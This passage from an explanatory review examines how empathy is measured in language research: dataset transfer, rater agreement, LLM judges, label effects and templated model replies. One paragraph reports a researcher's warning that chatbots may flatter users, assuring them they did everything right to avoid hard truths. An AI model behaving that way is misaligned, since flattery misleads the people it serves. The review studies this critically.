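The researchers also sorted the tasks into three groups. *Direct* tasks label the components of empathy named in their definitions, as the counselling codes do. *Abstract* tasks condense those components, as Condolence and EPITOME do. *Adjacent* tasks label something related, such as emotion. Earlier training on a direct task produced the greatest number of significant gains and the fewest significant losses. No abstract task gained significantly from earlier training.

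Direct tasks did worse in another experiment, in which the researchers gave the model only half of the target task's examples to see whether earlier training could make up for the rest. Direct tasks showed significant losses more often than the others did. If a definition is very specific, examples from other datasets may be a poor substitute for its own.

### Other explanations for failed transfer

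Lahnala and colleagues conclude that NLP needs precise definitions of empathy with several dimensions, and labels that match them. The experiment gives this some support, but transfer can also fail for reasons unrelated to definitions.

In EPITOME, the same workers scored the same replies for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. Yet training a model first on emotional reactions or explorations lowered its score for interpretations from .63 to .56. Conflicting theories of empathy can't explain the loss, because all three components were scored under one framework. Perfect transfer between different components would be surprising, and the extra training may have made it harder for the model to learn the next task.

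A few results look like training failures. After training on EPITOME's explorations, the model's F1 score for identifying the 32 emotions in EmpatheticDialogues fell from .39 to .04, about what guessing would give. After training on each of the other 16 tasks, it stayed between .36 and .38. It is hard to see why explorations alone would make the emotions impossible to learn. Because the statistical model predicted percentage changes, a 90% fall like this one could strongly influence which features appeared important.

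In 2018, Buechel and colleagues' best model predicted writers' empathy ratings in Empathic Reactions with a correlation of .40. The baseline in the preprint reached .92 on an extended version of the dataset. A newer model and more data could account for some of the improvement, but an increase from 16% to 85% of the variation explained is large enough to raise doubts about whether the two figures measure the same thing.

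The 306 pairs also provide less evidence than 306 independent observations would, because they reuse the same 18 tasks. The researchers split the pairs at random to fit and test their statistical model, so nearly every task would have appeared in both parts. The model could then have learned that a particular task is hard to improve and used its definition rating only to identify the task. A stricter test would fit the model without some of the datasets and then predict the results for those.

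Two of the paper's four authors rated the definitions, and all four had argued for more precise definitions in the 2022 audit. The two raters agreed well about the definitions and labels (Krippendorff's alpha of .86 and .83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about how likely each kind of text was to contain empathy (.46). Because the raters had similar views, their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Teams that write detailed definitions may also train their raters better or collect cleaner data, and either could improve transfer.

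All the data were in English, and RoBERTa-base is far less capable than current LLMs, which can follow a written definition without training on thousands of examples. The choice of definition may not affect current LLMs in the same way.

Even with these doubts, the losses are a good reason not to assume that a program trained on one empathy dataset can score another. None of the nine datasets comes from customer service. A phone company that wanted to grade its chatbot with a classifier trained on Reddit condolences would first need to label some of the chatbot's replies itself and check whether its labels matched the classifier's.

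## How far raters agree when they score empathy

A phone company that labels its chatbot's replies by hand needs to know whether two careful people would give the same reply the same label. If they wouldn't, the company can't tell whether its classifier is poor or its schema is vague. Kumar and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (preprint 2025, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). Experts, crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) and LLMs used four schemas to score 200 English conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help.

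### Four schemas, 21 questions

Two of the schemas are EPITOME, with its three scales, and the rating questions from EmpatheticDialogues, which cover empathy, relevance and fluency.

The third, *Perceived Empathy*, comes from an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak on whether AI can make people feel heard. 501 people recorded themselves describing a complicated personal situation, and each received a written reply from a stranger or from Bing's chatbot. Kumar and colleagues used only the strangers' replies. Raters answer nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Six are about how much the reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three are about how much emotional support and practical support the reply gives, and how much effort the writer put into it.

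Kumar and colleagues wrote the fourth schema, *Lend an Ear*, themselves, drawing on motivational interviewing, research on how doctors talk to patients, and empathy training. Raters score six behaviours from 1 to 5, the same six that the LLM judge scored in the coaching experiment. The three recommended behaviours are validating emotions, encouraging the seeker to say more, and paraphrasing to show understanding. The three discouraged behaviours are giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions. The conversations are four-minute chats about trouble at work, with an LLM as the seeker.

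A clerk who closes a bereaved customer's account would score well on Perceived Empathy's question about practical support, but Lend an Ear has no question on which closing the account would raise the clerk's score.

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each dataset, and raters applied each schema only to conversations from its own dataset. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They read a brief overview and then answered the same questions as the crowdworkers. The number of crowdworkers per conversation ranged from one for EPITOME to as many as 11 for Lend an Ear.

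### How well the experts agreed

The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58, so on a typical question they disagreed a little over 40% as much as they would by chance. Kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. The table gives the mean Kumar and colleagues report for each schema, along with the questions with the highest and lowest median agreement.

| Schema | Mean kappa | Highest | Lowest |
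|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.41 | Empathy, 0.53 | Fluency, 0.28 |
| EPITOME | 0.46 | Explorations, 0.76 | Interpretations, 0.29 |
| Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | Practical support, 0.77 | Cared for and seen, both 0.55 |
| Lend an Ear | 0.55 | Turning the talk to oneself, 0.70 | Validating emotions, 0.39 |

The ranking of the schemas is less certain than it looks. The preprint also lists kappa for every pair of experts on every question, and averaging those values gives 0.44 for EmpatheticDialogues and 0.55 for EPITOME, which would put EPITOME level with Lend an Ear. Fluency pulled down the EmpatheticDialogues average, though Kumar and colleagues blame the schema's single broad question about empathy. Experts agreed on that question about as well as they did on EPITOME's emotional reactions. Because each schema was applied to different conversations, it is also unclear whether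 Perceived Empathy has better questions or just replies that are easier to judge. Raters would have to apply all 21 questions to the same conversations to settle that.

Experts agreed well about whether a supporter had asked questions (0.76 in EPITOME, 0.69 in Lend an Ear) or given advice (0.77 in Perceived Empathy, 0.69 in Lend an Ear). They agreed much less about whether a supporter had conveyed understanding (0.29 for EPITOME's interpretations, 0.43 for the Lend an Ear question on paraphrasing).

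A rater can find a question or a piece of advice by looking for it, but to judge understanding, the rater has to work out what the seeker meant, whether the reply reflects it, and how closely it must do so to count. One expert might read "You must have a lot to sort out this week" as a perceptive remark about a burden the customer hadn't mentioned, while another might read it as a stock phrase that would suit any bereavement. Kumar and colleagues add that some questions can lead raters to guess at the supporter's intentions, which a transcript doesn't show.

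One expert accounts for much of the disagreement on interpretations. The second and third experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the first agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The pattern for validating emotions is similar. This looks more like one expert using a different threshold than all three guessing, and a session discussing examples might have fixed it. Communication researchers normally train coders until they reach a minimum level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues skipped this step so that experts and crowdworkers would do the same task, and they regard their figures as a lower bound on how well experts can agree.

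### Questions that overlap

Experts agreed at 0.60 on how far a reply would make someone feel *understood*, even though this requires guessing another person's reaction, so difficulty judging understanding doesn't explain every result. They may have agreed because each formed one general impression of the reply and used it to answer several questions.

Kumar and colleagues tested for such overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in the answers to one question that the answers to the others account for. A factor of 10 means that the other answers account for 90% of the variation. The factor was above 10 for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel validated nearly always thought it would also make them feel affirmed, accepted and seen, so asking all of these questions adds very little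 beyond asking one.

High agreement on six overlapping questions is therefore closer to one success than to six. Those questions also make up more than a quarter of the 21 used to calculate the overall median of 0.58. Kappa can't reveal this overlap because it is calculated separately for each question. Two experts could agree perfectly on "accepted" and "seen" even if neither score measured anything specific to acceptance or to being seen.

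All three EmpatheticDialogues questions also had factors above 10. Ratings for empathy and relevance are unlikely to account for over 90% of the variation in fluency ratings, so the method may overstate the overlap there. The result for Perceived Empathy is more plausible, because most people would struggle to explain the difference between feeling validated and feeling affirmed.

### One reply, scored twice

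One annotated conversation in the paper is a Reddit exchange scored with EPITOME. The seeker is lonely, and another user says "Being alone is difficult", mentions reconnecting with an old friend, and asks, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?"

All three experts scored the question 1 (weak) for explorations. They considered it superficial and thought it left the seeker or the seeker's friends to provide the support. The crowdworker scored it 2, the maximum. Both scores are reasonable. The writer did ask about the seeker's life, but a lonely person who has just written to strangers may well have no one else to turn to.

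For interpretations, the experts again gave a 1, citing "Being alone is difficult" because it paraphrases the seeker's situation and mood. The crowdworker gave a 2 and cited the passage about the old friend. The experts didn't count that passage as understanding because it doesn't directly address feelings. Under EPITOME, though, sharing a similar experience can count, so the crowdworker's choice of evidence has some basis.

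The two sets of scores differ by only one point on each scale, but the explanations show that the raters scored different sentences for interpretations, so that gap is more than a small disagreement about degree. If the crowdworker had given a 1 for interpretations, the two scores would have matched even though the raters were judging different sentences.

### Why crowdworkers scored higher

Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. Kumar and colleagues give two medians in their preprint, 0.33 in the results and 0.20 in the discussion. The 21 values they list have a median of 0.33, so that is the figure to use.

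The crowdworkers were also more generous, with higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of conversations and experts in 20%. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations where the supporter was dismissive by the experts' median rating, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts split this way, but there were more chances for a split among up to 11 crowdworkers per conversation than among three experts.

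One supporter in Lend an Ear wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts called this dismissive because it treats the seeker's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers each put it in a different category: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give supporters credit for good intentions, while experts judge only what the supporters wrote. Crowdworkers may also make less effort, or fail to recognise skilled support because they wouldn't write it themselves.

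If one group scores more generously than another, kappa can fall even when both rank replies in the same order. Suppose experts spread their scores evenly from 1 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and crowdworkers always give two points more. The average squared difference is 4, compared with 8 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Part of the gap between experts and crowdworkers could therefore come from how they use the scale. The coaching study by Kumar and colleagues gives some support for this, because lay participants who compared replies reliably picked the ones that fit the experts' criteria.

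The crowd's agreement with experts also varied by schema. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback, and on emotional reactions they agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.70, higher than any pair of experts had with each other. On Perceived Empathy, the crowd's agreement with experts ranged from 0.14 to 0.34. Training may have helped, but EPITOME also has a shorter scale and different questions, so it is unclear from this comparison how much.

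### Who comes closest to the seeker

Low agreement with experts matters most if the experts are right. Perceived Empathy provides a way to check this, because the people who described their problems also used six of the nine questions to rate the replies they received. Across those six questions, the median kappa with these people's own ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

Seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, and crowdworkers were generous too, so Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's advantage is artificial. Kappa rises when two groups are equally lenient, so the crowd could match seekers better without being any better at telling which replies had worked. A rank correlation would help because it measures only whether raters put the replies in a similar order, however lenient they are.

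Another possibility is that the experts were measuring how well a reply follows the theory of good support, which advises supporters to validate feelings, ask open questions and hold back advice. A seeker may care more that a stranger took the trouble to write. The experts' scores would then be a poor measure of how the reply felt to receive. Psychotherapy research makes this somewhat plausible. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clients and outside observers give only weakly related ratings of the working relationship between client and therapist, and that clients' ratings better predict how treatment turns out.

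Both explanations could be true, and neither makes the crowd a good substitute for the seeker. A kappa of 0.33 is well below the 0.58 the experts reached with each other. But a company that wants to know whether customers felt cared for should be wary of relying on expert labels alone, even when the experts agree.

### How reliable the LLM judge was

The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts at a median of 0.60, about as much as the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, it tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67. For the crowd, the same correlation was 0.17. Matthew Groh, one of the paper's authors, told Kellogg Insight (*Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?*, 2026) that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is".

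The important exception is whether supporters had dismissed the seeker's emotions. Experts agreed moderately on this question (0.49), but the judge agreed with them at only 0.17. In a supplementary comparison that also covered GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two types of prompt, none of the six combinations scored above 0.14 on it. These judges were worst at detecting dismissive replies, which a company might especially want an automatic judge to catch.

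The comparison with humans was also uneven in the judge's favour:

- **A steadier target:** Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts' ratings, which evens out individual quirks. They compared each expert with one other expert.
- **More guidance:** The judge's prompt contained a long guide to good support and three conversations with expert scores. The crowdworkers had much less to go on.
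- **Familiar material:** The guide criticises sample replies to a seeker who feels "detached from everything" and has given up yoga. The seeker in one of the test conversations describes the same troubles in nearly the same words.

Agreement also depended on the model. When the prompt included expert-scored examples, median agreement was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o, according to the supplementary figures. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. In the psychotherapy study, however, Chen and colleagues gave identical prompts to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and overall agreement with human raters varied only from 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

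The guide in the prompt determines what the judge treats as empathy. According to its ending, the main goal with someone who is hurting is to make them feel seen and heard, "not to instantly fix the problem". That suits a support forum, but a judge with the same instructions would probably mark down the clerk who closes the bereaved customer's account in two minutes. The judge might also miss excessive validation, since none of the 21 questions covers whether a comforting statement is true. Groh warned in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that chatbots may avoid hard truths by assuring people they did everything right.

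On the six Perceived Empathy questions that seekers also answered, the judge's agreement was 0.45 to 0.63 with experts but only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd. The crowd's scores were closer to the seekers' than the experts' were, so by matching the experts, the judge may also differ more from the seekers.

Readers also need to know which statistic supports a claim that a judge is accurate. Many researchers treat expert labels as correct answers and report the judge's F1 score. Kumar and colleagues scored an expert in the same way to show how misleading this can be. The average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 for EPITOME and 32.0 for Perceived Empathy, although experts agreed better on Perceived Empathy by weighted kappa. Exact matches are harder on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale than on EPITOME's three-point scale, and F1 counts a near miss as an error. Splitting a scale into "low" and "high"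 raises F1. For the "accepted" question, F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16.4 on the full scale and between 45 and 94.7 after a split, depending on where the researchers divided the scale.

### Therapy transcripts

Understanding is not always the hardest quality to score. Chen and colleagues had three students with some training in psychology apply EPITOME's scales to 50 things therapists said in real sessions. The students agreed more on interpretations than on emotional reactions, whereas the experts who scored Reddit replies agreed more on emotional reactions.

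The published figures look much higher than those of Kumar and colleagues, but they describe something different. Chen and colleagues report an intraclass correlation for the *average* of three raters, which is steadier than any one rater's scores. A standard formula converts it into an estimate for a single rater:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reliability of the average and $k$ is the number of raters. For interpretations, the single-rater reliability is 0.763/(3 − 2 × 0.763), or about 0.52. This reliability is close in meaning to weighted kappa with squared distances, so the two are roughly comparable.

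| EPITOME scale | Reddit replies, experts (weighted kappa) | Therapy, average of three students | Therapy, one student (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

After conversion, agreement in therapy is still higher on interpretations but lower on the other two scales, so the therapy setting didn't make EPITOME more reliable in general.

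Training could explain the better result for interpretations. The students attended workshops where they reviewed definitions, practised on examples and discussed their answers. Chen and colleagues also chose the sample to include a balance of labels, and more varied material tends to raise measures of agreement. Even so, the two experts who agreed most about interpretations in the Reddit replies, at 0.62, agreed more than the students did.

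Chen and colleagues also tested whether the labels relate to anything outside the rating exercise. They used an LLM to label about 120,000 therapist utterances. Interpretations, emotional reactions and reflections (restating or building on what the client said) tended to occur together, while explorations formed a separate group. Clients disclosed more after utterances that scored higher for either group, with a standardised coefficient of 0.086 for each. This association is very small and doesn't show that the therapist's words caused the disclosure, but it is evidence about the labels' validity, which agreement between raters can't provide.

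### Customer service and eye care

The highest agreement comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao that human workers took over when an AI agent couldn't finish them. An LLM scored the empathy of the workers' messages as 1 for a mechanical response, 2 for general or templated empathy, and 3 for empathy that fits the customer's situation. Kappa between the LLM's scores and human labels was 0.88.

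Two research assistants labelled 500 chats using the same scale and examples as the model's prompt, then discussed their disagreements until they had one label per chat. The figure of 0.88 compares the model with that final label, so it doesn't show that two people would agree so well independently. Wang and colleagues had also refined the prompt by studying difficult cases and adding rules, for example that a standard apology alone doesn't count as high empathy and that the model should score low when a chat contains little evidence.

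These rules make the scale easier to apply. Distinguishing templates from personal messages also makes sense for Taobao, where workers often use set phrases. But the distinction may not matter to customers. Wang and colleagues compared chats that workers took over for different reasons. When an algorithm had detected a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than in similar chats that a human had handled throughout. When the algorithm had detected a request beyond the AI's abilities, ratings were not significantly lower. The workers' average empathy scores were almost the same in the two cases, at 1.71 and 1.73.

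Scores for seeking information, providing solutions and taking the initiative were lower with frustrated customers. These customers may therefore have cared more about practical effort than sympathetic wording. The evidence is indirect because customers rated the whole chat, including the AI's failed attempt, while the empathy score covered only the worker's later messages.

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers to patients' questions about their eyes. Their weighted kappa for empathy was 0.65, somewhat higher than the 0.58 among the communication experts but far below 0.88. An LLM judge agreed with the senior doctor at 0.80 and with the trainee at 0.74, so it agreed with each doctor more than they agreed with each other.

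None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a narrow setting, because the researchers also changed the scale, the raters and their training. A better test keeps the conversations the same and changes only the instructions. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes such a test by Li and others, who had LLMs rate the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, but the best combination of model and instructions still reached a correlation of only about 0.50. The evidence for clearer instructions is thus stronger than the evidence for narrower settings, though a narrow setting probably makes clear instructions easier to write.

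### When the judges are all models

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that people agree too little about emotional support for their ratings to serve as the standard for a test. They put the ceiling on that agreement at a correlation of about 0.45. Instead of relying on human ratings, they built a rubric for qualities such as knowing when not to give advice, and checked it mainly by measuring whether LLM judges from five model families agreed.

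The five judges' individual correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, and the group's was about 0.84. Averaging alone could produce most of that rise. If the scores of any two judges correlate at about 0.5, the formula for combining raters gives an average of five a reliability of 0.83. This is true whether the judges agree because they are accurate or because they share a bias, since averaging removes only the errors they don't have in common. Models that learned from similar text may well give high scores to the same sympathetic phrases.

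Agreement between different judge models is more informative than agreement between repeated runs of one judge. Huang and colleagues found that two runs of the same judge differed by only about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while different judges differed by about 1.4, so repeated runs of one judge would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

They also rewrote the rubric so that judges could count things instead of forming an impression. This reduced the spread between strong judges by 85%, but barely changed the scores of a small, weak model. The improvement could mean that the new wording fixed a vague rubric, or that the judges now agreed about something simpler. For example, judges who count pieces of advice will agree on the number, but that number doesn't show whether the seeker asked for advice.

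When Huang and colleagues compared their rubric with human ratings, the correlation was about 0.40, and only 0.15 by a measure that handles tied scores better. The low figure may be weak evidence about the rubric, because the ratings came from supporters judging the relevance of their own replies, and most were near the top of the scale. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a trial in which people apply the same rubric. They also tested the rubric on artificial models with known behaviours, and its scores matched 13 of 16 predictions about how the models would rank. Such a test can show that a rubric detects when a model gives too much advice, for example, but only seekers can report whether the advice was unwelcome.

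## Experiments on what raises or lowers an empathy rating

Researchers can test what raises or lowers an empathy rating by changing one thing about a reply and keeping the rest the same. Participants usually read a short account of someone's experience, then rate how empathetic replies by people or language models are. Researchers also control what participants know about who wrote each reply. If they hide the source, a difference in average ratings should come from the text. If they show it, participants may also react to the label. Researchers can isolate the label's effect by misstating the source, for instance by presenting a model's reply as a stranger's.

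### Ratings with the source hidden

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers used ten first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones, and had a January 2024 version of GPT-4 write five replies to each. In the first two experiments, the human replies were written by five online workers, whom the researchers had picked from a group of ten for the quality of their writing. In the last two, five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. For each account, participants read one human reply and one by GPT-4, rated the compassion in both from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

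| Experiment | Human writers | Source | GPT-4's lead in compassion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected online workers | Hidden | 0.58 |
| 2 | Selected online workers | Hidden | 0.65 |
| 2 | Selected online workers | Shown | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Hidden | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Shown | 0.50 |

Participants in the third experiment chose GPT-4's reply over the crisis volunteer's 74% of the time when they didn't know the source and 62% of the time when they did. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments.

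Other researchers have found the same thing with other models. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, had 500 online participants rate replies to 101 Reddit posts without knowing who wrote them. Replies by people with psychology degrees averaged 3.71 out of 5, while those by GPT-4 Turbo (2023), Llama 3.1 (2024) and Qwen2.5 (2024) averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. They also cite a pooled analysis in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

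The size of the AI's lead depends on who writes the human replies. Hundreds of participants rated the replies in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, but only ten people wrote the human ones, and the crisis volunteers had trained to answer telephone calls, not to write. In one experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o (2024) led by 0.83 points on a seven-point empathy scale. The next experiment reused the accounts and replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, and the AI's lead fell to 0.18. The participants were students in both experiments, but the accounts and the AI replies had changed too, so better human writing may not explain the whole drop, though Wenger and colleagues think it is the likely reason.

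Most of these raters were online workers or students, and Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers score more generously than experts. This would favour the models only if crowdworkers were especially generous to features that models use more often.

### The same kind of reply under a different label

Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies, with over 6,000 participants, by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues on how people respond to a reply when told that a person or an AI wrote it. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was, but GPT-4 (June 2023 version) wrote every reply. Participants who believed a person had written to them rated the reply 0.34 standard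 deviations more empathetic.

The replies weren't identical, because each answered a different story. But the same model wrote them all from the same instructions, and each participant saw a randomly chosen label, so the two groups' replies should have been equally good on average. An effect of 0.34 means that a random participant from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

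Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this experiment for a university class with Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 272 participants. The effect was 0.47. The write-up gives two different pairs of averages for the main result (8.03 and 8.94 in the text, 8.46 and 9.15 in the statistical output), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the "human" label has the higher average in both pairs.

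The label can also affect judgements unrelated to empathy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared ratings of advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. Participants rated the "human" advice as more empathetic than the "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations, and as more reliable by 0.28. They found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels. Advice labelled "human with AI" was rated no better than advice labelled "AI". Some of the drop in empathy ratings may therefore reflect a general distrust of AI advice.

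Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both the real author and the stated author of replies. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that replies by Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, made people feel more heard than replies by strangers, but people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues add that these effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by either source when the labels were truthful. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4 kept part of its lead over human responders when its replies were truthfully labelled. One possible reason is that their participants judged replies to somebody else, while participants in the Bing experiment had described their own situations.

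If comparable replies get different scores because of their labels, perceived empathy depends on what the reader believes about the writer as well as on the text. An empathy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the raters were told about the writer.

### Whether hiding the source solves the problem

An evaluator can respond that the label interferes with measuring the wording, so the source should be hidden. This is a sound way to measure expressed empathy. It also seems to suit a phone company choosing between two drafts of a chatbot's reply, since customers will see the same label on both.

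That works only if the label lowers every reply's score by about the same amount, and Zhao's results suggest that it may not. The "AI" label significantly lowered ratings of affective empathy and of motivation to help, but its effect on cognitive empathy was smaller and not statistically significant. Zhao notes that Rubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their second study. "I feel so sad for you" might therefore lose more from the label than "You must have a lot to sort out this week", and could score lower with customers who know the source even if it scored higher with raters who didn't. To test this, the company could have one group rate both drafts with the label and another group rate them without it.

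Readers may also guess the source. According to Wenger and colleagues, participants in research by Rubin and colleagues rated supposedly human replies lower the more they suspected AI had edited them. Zhao found no clear sign of this in a much smaller sample. If suspicion does lower ratings, hiding the label won't fully remove its effect, especially as people learn to recognise how models write.

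The label may also be useful information. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that real human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it stops doing so when it takes little effort or is automated. A friend who writes "I'm so sorry about your father" may also come to the funeral. The same words from a chatbot give no reason to expect that, so a reader who rates them lower isn't necessarily making a mistake. If this is right, an evaluator who hides the source removes part of what people value in empathy.

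People's choices are consistent with this proposal. In the two experiments by Wenger and colleagues described above, participants chose in advance whether to hear from a human or an AI, and the labels were truthful. They chose the human 58% of the time in one experiment and 62% in the other, even though they rated the AI's replies higher when they read them. A general reluctance to use AI would explain these choices equally well.

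### Reply length

Models often write more than people do, and a longer reply may seem more caring just because it looks like more work. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's medical answers, which raters found more empathetic than physicians', were also significantly longer. The ratings therefore don't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Length doesn't always explain why models outscore people on empathy. In the ratings by Gueorguieva and colleagues, three models outscored people without writing longer replies on average. The human replies averaged 234 words. Llama 3.1 averaged 147 and Qwen2.5 averaged 166, yet both scored over 0.4 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo also averaged 234 words, despite an instruction to stop at 150. Longer replies may still score higher than shorter ones by the same writer.

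Researchers can also match the lengths in advance. Yin and colleagues adjusted Bing Chat's replies to the median length of the human ones, according to cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on experimental methods. Length isn't a problem in the experiments that change only the label, because the same model writes the replies for both groups.

Apparent effort may matter more than the number of words. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort the writer seemed to have made, and GPT-4o's replies scored higher than the human ones. In their second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 point higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies. People who like a reply may assume that the writer worked hard on it, so this doesn't establish that perceived effort raises empathy ratings.

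Whether to equalise response length depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher comparing wording should equalise it, but a phone company should use the lengths its customers will see, because a bereaved customer who wants to finish in two minutes may not welcome 234 words of sympathy.

### A template that most model replies fit

Ratings alone can't show what readers like in the models' replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore coded the language itself, using ten "tactics":

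- **Emotional expression (X):** "I'm so sorry to hear that."
- **Validation (V):** telling seekers that their feelings are normal.
- **Paraphrasing (P):** restating what the seeker described.
- **Empowerment (E):** praising the seeker's strengths.
- **Reappraisal (R):** suggesting another way to see the situation.
- **Advice (A)** and **information (I)**.
- **Self-disclosure, assistance and questioning:** sharing a similar experience, offering to do something, and asking to know more.

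Three raters marked which phrases used which tactic. On a test set of 100 replies, their agreement was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha. After they had settled their disagreements, one of them coded the rest. The researchers then wrote each reply as a string of letters, counting several pieces of advice in a row as a single A. This let them search for common sequences with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. The opening of the template they found is

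`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

A question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign means one or more items from the brackets. A reply that fits may begin with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases or validates, may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement, and gives advice, information or more paraphrasing. The full template continues with a comforting passage (V, X, E or R) and a practical one (A, I or P), then another of each. A reply fits if it begins with the full sequence, or if a shorter version of the template covers the whole reply.

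The researchers developed the template on 593 replies that 27 psychology graduates wrote as if to a close friend. They tested it on 3,962 replies by Reddit users whose comments had received the most votes. A language model coded this second set.

| Writers | Replies that fit | Average share of a fitting reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| **First set** | | |
| Psychology graduates | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 83% | 85% |
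| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 90% | 92% |
| **Second set** | | |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 60% | 81% |

The template is less strict than the word suggests. "That sounds awful. Try calling the clinic" would fit, because it validates and then advises. The service-desk reply from earlier probably would not, because its promise to close the account counts as assistance, which the template does not include even though the customer wanted it. In the first set, GPT-4 Turbo never offered assistance, and the other two models did so in at most 11% of replies.

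The comparison also exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each model's replies came from one system following one prompt, while the graduates' replies came from 27 people with different habits. One counsellor's replies might look fairly uniform too. The researchers also built the template around the way the models write. It has no place for self-disclosure, which 68% of the Reddit comments included, so a template that began with a personal story might fit Reddit users much better. Even so, the three model families share a strikingly large part of one structure.

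Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models get high empathy ratings because they have learned a template that people like. A direct test would compare human replies that follow the template with human replies that don't. If they are right, the replies that follow the template should score higher.

A model can win when participants give one overall empathy rating but do badly on questions written by specialists. The models in the first set asked questions in at most 11% of their replies, so most of the replies would score 0 for explorations under EPITOME. They gave advice in 89% to 99% of replies, which Lend an Ear discourages when the seeker hasn't asked for it.

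Rating replies one at a time also hides repetition. Each of the 500 participants read four to eight replies, a mix of human and model ones. The first reply that restates a problem, calls the feelings understandable and offers suggestions may seem attentive. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every evening will see that sequence repeatedly and may begin to doubt that it reflects anything about them. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern after several interactions, but they didn't test this. Researchers could have the same people rate twenty replies from one model in a row and check whether the later ones score lower. They could also analyse a model's replies as a set to see whether it answers every problem in the same way.

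### Crowd wisdom and placebos

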